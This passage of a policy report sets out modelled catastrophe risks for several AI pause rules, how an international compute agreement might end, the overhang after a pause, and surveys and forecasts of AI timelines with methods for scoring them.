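| Option | Rule | Gan's chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | 71% for a 12-month pause |
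| Divided compute | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to safety research that companies must publish | 41% |
| Older models for research | Companies can use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | 87% |
| Limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate the danger, and each company must stay below, say, 1% a month | 97% |

The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best of the four if assessors can apply it well, because it slows development most when models are most dangerous. In Gan's model, that slowdown makes the limit fail when there is an unrestrained rival, because the leader stays at a dangerous level while the rival catches up, and the world then faces danger from both. Without a rival, the limit reduces the chance of catastrophe in the same model from 75% to 65%.

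These percentages apply if the country that finishes first also ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk is at least 86% under all four options. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might adopt similar rules rather than race throughout, and that the United States could speed up again if China got close.

Dividing compute still leaves an overhang. The rule allows 5% of compute for capability research, and the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% would. If companies later went back to spending half their compute on capability research, the effective amount would rise fivefold, from 10% to 50%. Under Gan's square-root rule, progress would then be about 2.2 times as fast, before counting any new chips.

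### How an agreement would end

Proposals for a pause have given much less attention to how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly describe how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke considers an agreement among countries to limit the compute used to train any one model, and recommends that it last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI that escapes human control. If the countries could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

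A condition for ending a pause may be easy to check but be a poor measure of safety. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show that developers have solved the safety problem. A fixed end date also encourages companies to prepare for it, which would make the restart faster. An expert council could judge the danger more directly, though governments might disagree with its conclusions.

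A country could withdraw early with four months' notice. Finke chose that period by imagining a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to compete and is starting to build a data centre. The signatories would need to be able to leave before the data centre was finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives much longer times for some very large projects.

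| Project | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest data centre for leading AI models so far | About 4 months | Finke |
| Fastest planned data centre using about a gigawatt | 12 months | Finke |
| Crusoe's expansion in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts | 2 years from the start of construction | Epoch AI |
| Meta's Hyperion, over 1.5 gigawatts | 4 to 5 years | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI |

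Four months is a cautious choice because it is based on the fastest project so far. It may still be too long if builders get faster, or if the limit is low enough for a much smaller data centre to reach it. It also applies only to a country that already has the chips. A country that first had to upgrade a factory to make them would need years.

### Why a pause could end in a jump

Critics argue that a pause would replace a fairly steady rise in capability with a sudden one. Suppose a developer stops for a year while its research capacity keeps doubling annually. By the simplified calculation, one year after restarting it would be only five months behind where it would have been without the pause, and after another year a little over two months behind. As the developer caught up, society would have less time to adapt to each new level of capability than if development had never stopped.

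The timing could make this worse, because governments might gain a year with today's models, which they already partly understand, and lose months with later models that are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. If the agreement collapsed because the countries no longer trusted one another, they would also be racing each other when they restarted. The AI Futures Project, which supports pacing, accepts that an international agreement could leave a lot of unused compute as "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff.

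AI Impacts found no good example of a past technology that rapidly returned to its old trend after a halt. But a reader of its blog points out that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record.

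### Fewer chips, more safety research and smaller steps

Supporters of a pause can answer that governments could also limit the growth of compute. If research capacity grew half as fast during a two-year pause and then returned to its normal rate, it would double during the pause instead of quadrupling, and catching up would take 7.0 months rather than 3.9.

A halt might also slow chip growth by itself, but companies would still want chips to serve customers, especially under a rule that reserves all compute for that purpose. Builders would finish data centres that were under construction when the pause began. A long pause would probably slow chip growth more than a short one, because manufacturers would have time to cancel factory upgrades, which would take about two years to complete after a restart.

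Researchers could also use the pause to make later models safer. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. If both countries commit to equal, verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model by nearly two-thirds. The second, as before, is that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without the second, the 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

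*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that safety research would go well during a pause. It argues that safety and capability research are almost inseparable. It also argues that alignment researchers did mostly theoretical work before GPT-3 (2020) because they had nothing like a general intelligence to study. That history is weak evidence about a pause today, when researchers would have far stronger models to experiment on. But they still couldn't test their methods on the next generation of models, which might have new problems.

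Governments could also release the overhang slowly. Finke imagines raising the compute limit in steps. Suppose that after a two-year pause, developers could at first use only the research capacity they had before it, and that the limit then doubled every six months. The first 12 months' worth of work would take about 9.5 months instead of 3.9, and developers would need two years to bring all their capacity into use.

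A gradual restart needs an agreement that still works when the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a sudden end to a limit on training compute plausible but far from inevitable. A government might repeal the limit or fail to renew it, or the limit might end all at once when a condition is met. A sudden end is also possible under Finke's plan, because the countries could end the agreement after five years if they failed to agree on conditions for relaxing it. The AI Futures Project's proposed international agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would presumably leave much less compute to release if the agreement collapsed.

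## Surveys and the record of forecasts

Some key numbers in Gan's model of a pause come from forecasters' judgement, as they do in many other models of AI progress. Researchers collect these judgements through surveys, prediction websites and written scenarios, and some of the forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

A forecaster can expect human-level AI soon without expecting a sudden jump. One forecaster might expect it in 2029, after three more years of steady improvement, while another might expect slow progress until 2060 and then ten years' worth of progress in a month. Most survey questions are only about when AI will reach some level, so the answers can't distinguish these two kinds of path.

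### Human-level AI in 2042 or 2098

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

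| Survey | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those years are the time that passed, and the other 19 come from changed expectations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier rounds, so new wording does not explain the drop, at least up to 2023.

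AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 or any of the 2026 models. Only 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

The date also depends heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, the answer was 2098, compared with 2042 for every task. It is hard to see which occupations would need another 56 years once machines could do every task better and more cheaply, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. An early summary, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), says that the headline date is biased because it leaves out the answers about occupations.

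Survey results also depend on statistical choices. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst fits a curve to each set and then combines the curves. If three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 90%, 10% and 10%, the average is 37% but the median is 10%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) suggests reporting a range instead of one date. For the 2023 survey, it gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

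### What researchers expect after human-level AI

A few survey questions are about speed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which researchers estimated the chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase after human-level AI. Most expected a large speed-up eventually but not immediately, with median estimates of 20% within two years and 80% within 30.

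AI Impacts also asked the researchers how likely it is that an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81 to 100% | 12% |
| 61 to 80% | 17% |
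| 41 to 60% | 21% |
| 21 to 40% | 24% |
| 0 to 20% | 26% |

Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 43%. The median answer in the 2022 survey was "about even". A researcher could accept the argument and still not expect the outcome it predicts for decades, because it applies only once AI does nearly all the research.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which can then do the same with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could move the 26% by eight or nine points either way. The definition matters here too,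 because people who think AI already helps to build its successors may see no sign of a tenfold speed-up.

Cunningham and colleagues cite one forecast that is clearly about speed. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave an 8 to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

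Fast progress in AI might not produce fast economic growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reviews a survey of 560 people, including economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year even if AI progressed rapidly, whereas Christiano's "slow" takeoff would need growth of 19% a year.

### How 23% of experts became a 23% chance

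The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 to its standing panel of AI experts and asked them what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match to what happened. For the "rapid" scenario, the average answer was 23%.

According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and corrected the wording after a reader objected. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) uses the uncorrected wording in his summary of the results.

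The two statements can mean different things. One panelist might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will agree on the rapid scenario. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

### Forecasts that progress overtook

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

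On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos. In 18 days, the record had covered almost nine-tenths of the growth, counted in doublings, that experts expected for the rest of the year. For their forecast of 3.4 hours to be right, the record could rise only 10% more by the end of December. At AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, it would more than triple by then.

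Part of this jump was a change in what outsiders knew. Anthropic had published a description of Mythos in April, so a stronger model existed before METR added it to the chart. The experts also expected slow growth later on. Their median forecast was that AI would reach eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability in 2030, which means task length would double about every 18 months from 1.5 hours.

The experts also forecast a best score of 14% on a hard coding test, and a model has since scored 33%. But the model was tested on an older set of problems, which may have been easier or may have appeared in its training data, so the time-horizon result is stronger evidence that the experts were too cautious.

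Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model without help (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024)). Today's coding agents can probably do both.

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. FRI's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, and six were unsolved when the panel answered. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts forecast 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of the six, the Riemann Hypothesis. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check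 each step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

If the proof holds, even the optimists should be surprised, because an 81% chance by 2040 is only about 10% a year when spread evenly over the 15 years. A 30% chance is about 2% a year.

### A forecast of acceleration

Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password-lock experiments, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work. Even if AI accounts for just over half of the extra 0.9, it has raised the speed by a factor of about 1.45, which is above Greenblatt's range.

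That doesn't clearly refute Greenblatt. According to thezvi, METR's interval runs from about 1.3 to 3. At the lower end, halving the extra 0.3 would give 1.15, which is within Greenblatt's range. METR's own staff were also surprised, thezvi notes, so people close to the evidence had not agreed on a low number just to be polite to sceptics.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own research and trigger an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, while his median had already moved to 2028. If a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 45% to later years, for example, the most likely year is 2027, but the total only passes 50% in 2028. Critics who treat the scenario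 as a promise for 2027 therefore hold Kokotajlo and his colleagues to an earlier date than they gave.

The authors graded their own predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, what the scenario fits into 12 months takes about 18. The scenario covers 33 months from publication to the end of 2027, so

$$\frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{33}{0.75} = 44 \text{ months,}$$

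which would move its ending to mid-2029 or the end of 2028. For a scenario this specific, that is a fairly good record. But the authors chose how to grade themselves, and the calculation assumes a constant pace, whereas the scenario's most important claim is that progress will speed up.

Recent evidence on that claim conflicts. Thezvi reads METR's findings at Anthropic as showing that the acceleration of research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario badly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Both could be right, because AI might speed up research by doing many short tasks.

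### Dates that moved later while scores rose

Forecasters sometimes push their dates back even as AI improves. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2027 in January 2025 to 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. One reason was an argument that a large gap would remain between test tasks and real work even after AI scored highly on benchmarks.

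The December 2025 model from his group, the AI Futures Project, forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against that assumption.

Crowd forecasts moved later too. By 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to about five, which implies a date of about 2030. In July 2026 the site's date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch's index was rising by about 15 points a year. The later date and the rising scores may be consistent, because the Metaculus question also requires robotic skills, and better scores in coding and mathematics are weak evidence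 of those.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they have different end points.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | An intelligence explosion |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | AI can build its own successor without people |
| Chan and colleagues | Mid-2028, on some extrapolations | AI can do research projects that take people months |
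| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | A general AI system, including robotic skills |
| AI Impacts survey, answers from 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply |
| FRI experts | Median of 2050 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project reversed direction during 2026. Its mid-year update gave slightly earlier dates for its automated coder and defined that milestone more precisely. AI reaches it when the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A company could prefer to keep the AI long before it could do without the programmers, so the milestone may arrive before coding is fully automatic. The group's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

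Clark's two figures imply that the chance rises quickly. If his first date means the end of 2027 and the AI he describes has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in 2028 is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) matters partly because its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and it describes the evidence for one as preliminary.

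The mid-2028 extrapolation extends METR's time horizons at about one doubling every three months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling time of 89 days gives about 11,000 hours by mid-2028, or more than five working years. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 1,200 hours, or seven working months. The extrapolation's "months" therefore matches the slower trend and is cautious for the faster one.

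The paper's estimate of speed is separate from its date. Chan and colleagues calculate that research could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and that shortages of compute and data don't get in the way. Nine doublings then take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months.}$$

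After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If each doubling took 90% as long as the last, reaching the same speed-up would take more than three years. In two of the three research fields that the 76% figure is based on, the uncertainty range also includes values at which progress would slow down.

FRI's median date of 2050 depends on a different condition, that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. With an even chance of agreement by 2050 if the condition is met, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, so the 50% date without the condition would be later. FRI also sets a demanding standard, since AGI has to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation.

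People who work on AI expect more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think that by then it could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, but people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job there.

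Bengio and colleagues think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly level off, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

### How to score a forecast of a rare jump

A forecast of a jump can be scored only if the jump is defined in advance. A usable definition might be "a new model scores at least 15 points above the previous two years' trend on Epoch's index", where 15 points is about one year of progress. Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5 points above trend, would not count. Without such a definition, a believer in jumps could cite ARC-AGI-3, a sceptic could cite Epoch's index, and both could claim to have been right.

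A common scoring method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a jump a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%.

| Outcome | Score for the 2% forecast | Score for the 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No jump this year | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
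| A jump this year | 0.9604 | 0.8100 |

The forecaster who gives a 2% chance of a jump scores slightly better than the other in every year without a jump, but much worse in a year with one. A single jump outweighs the lead gained over about 16 years without one, so it can reverse their ranking.

Years without a jump are also very weak evidence about which forecast is right. Ten such years in a row would happen 35% of the time if the true chance of a jump were 10% a year, and 82% of the time if it were 2%. A decade without a jump therefore favours the lower forecast by only 2.3 to 1, and it would take about 35 years without one to favour it by 20 to 1.

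Asking about many skills at once would produce results faster, but the results would not be independent. FRI's questions about time horizons, coding and mathematics all depend on the same few AI models. If one of those models is much stronger than expected, the cautious forecasters miss on every question, and counting each miss separately exaggerates the evidence against them. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The misses of 2026 are a good reason to distrust the slowest forecasts of benchmark scores, but they can't show whether surveys, trend lines or detailed forecasting models best predict a jump.

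Forecasts of what happens after human-level AI are even harder to score. Nobody can check the estimated 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years until human-level AI has existed for two years.
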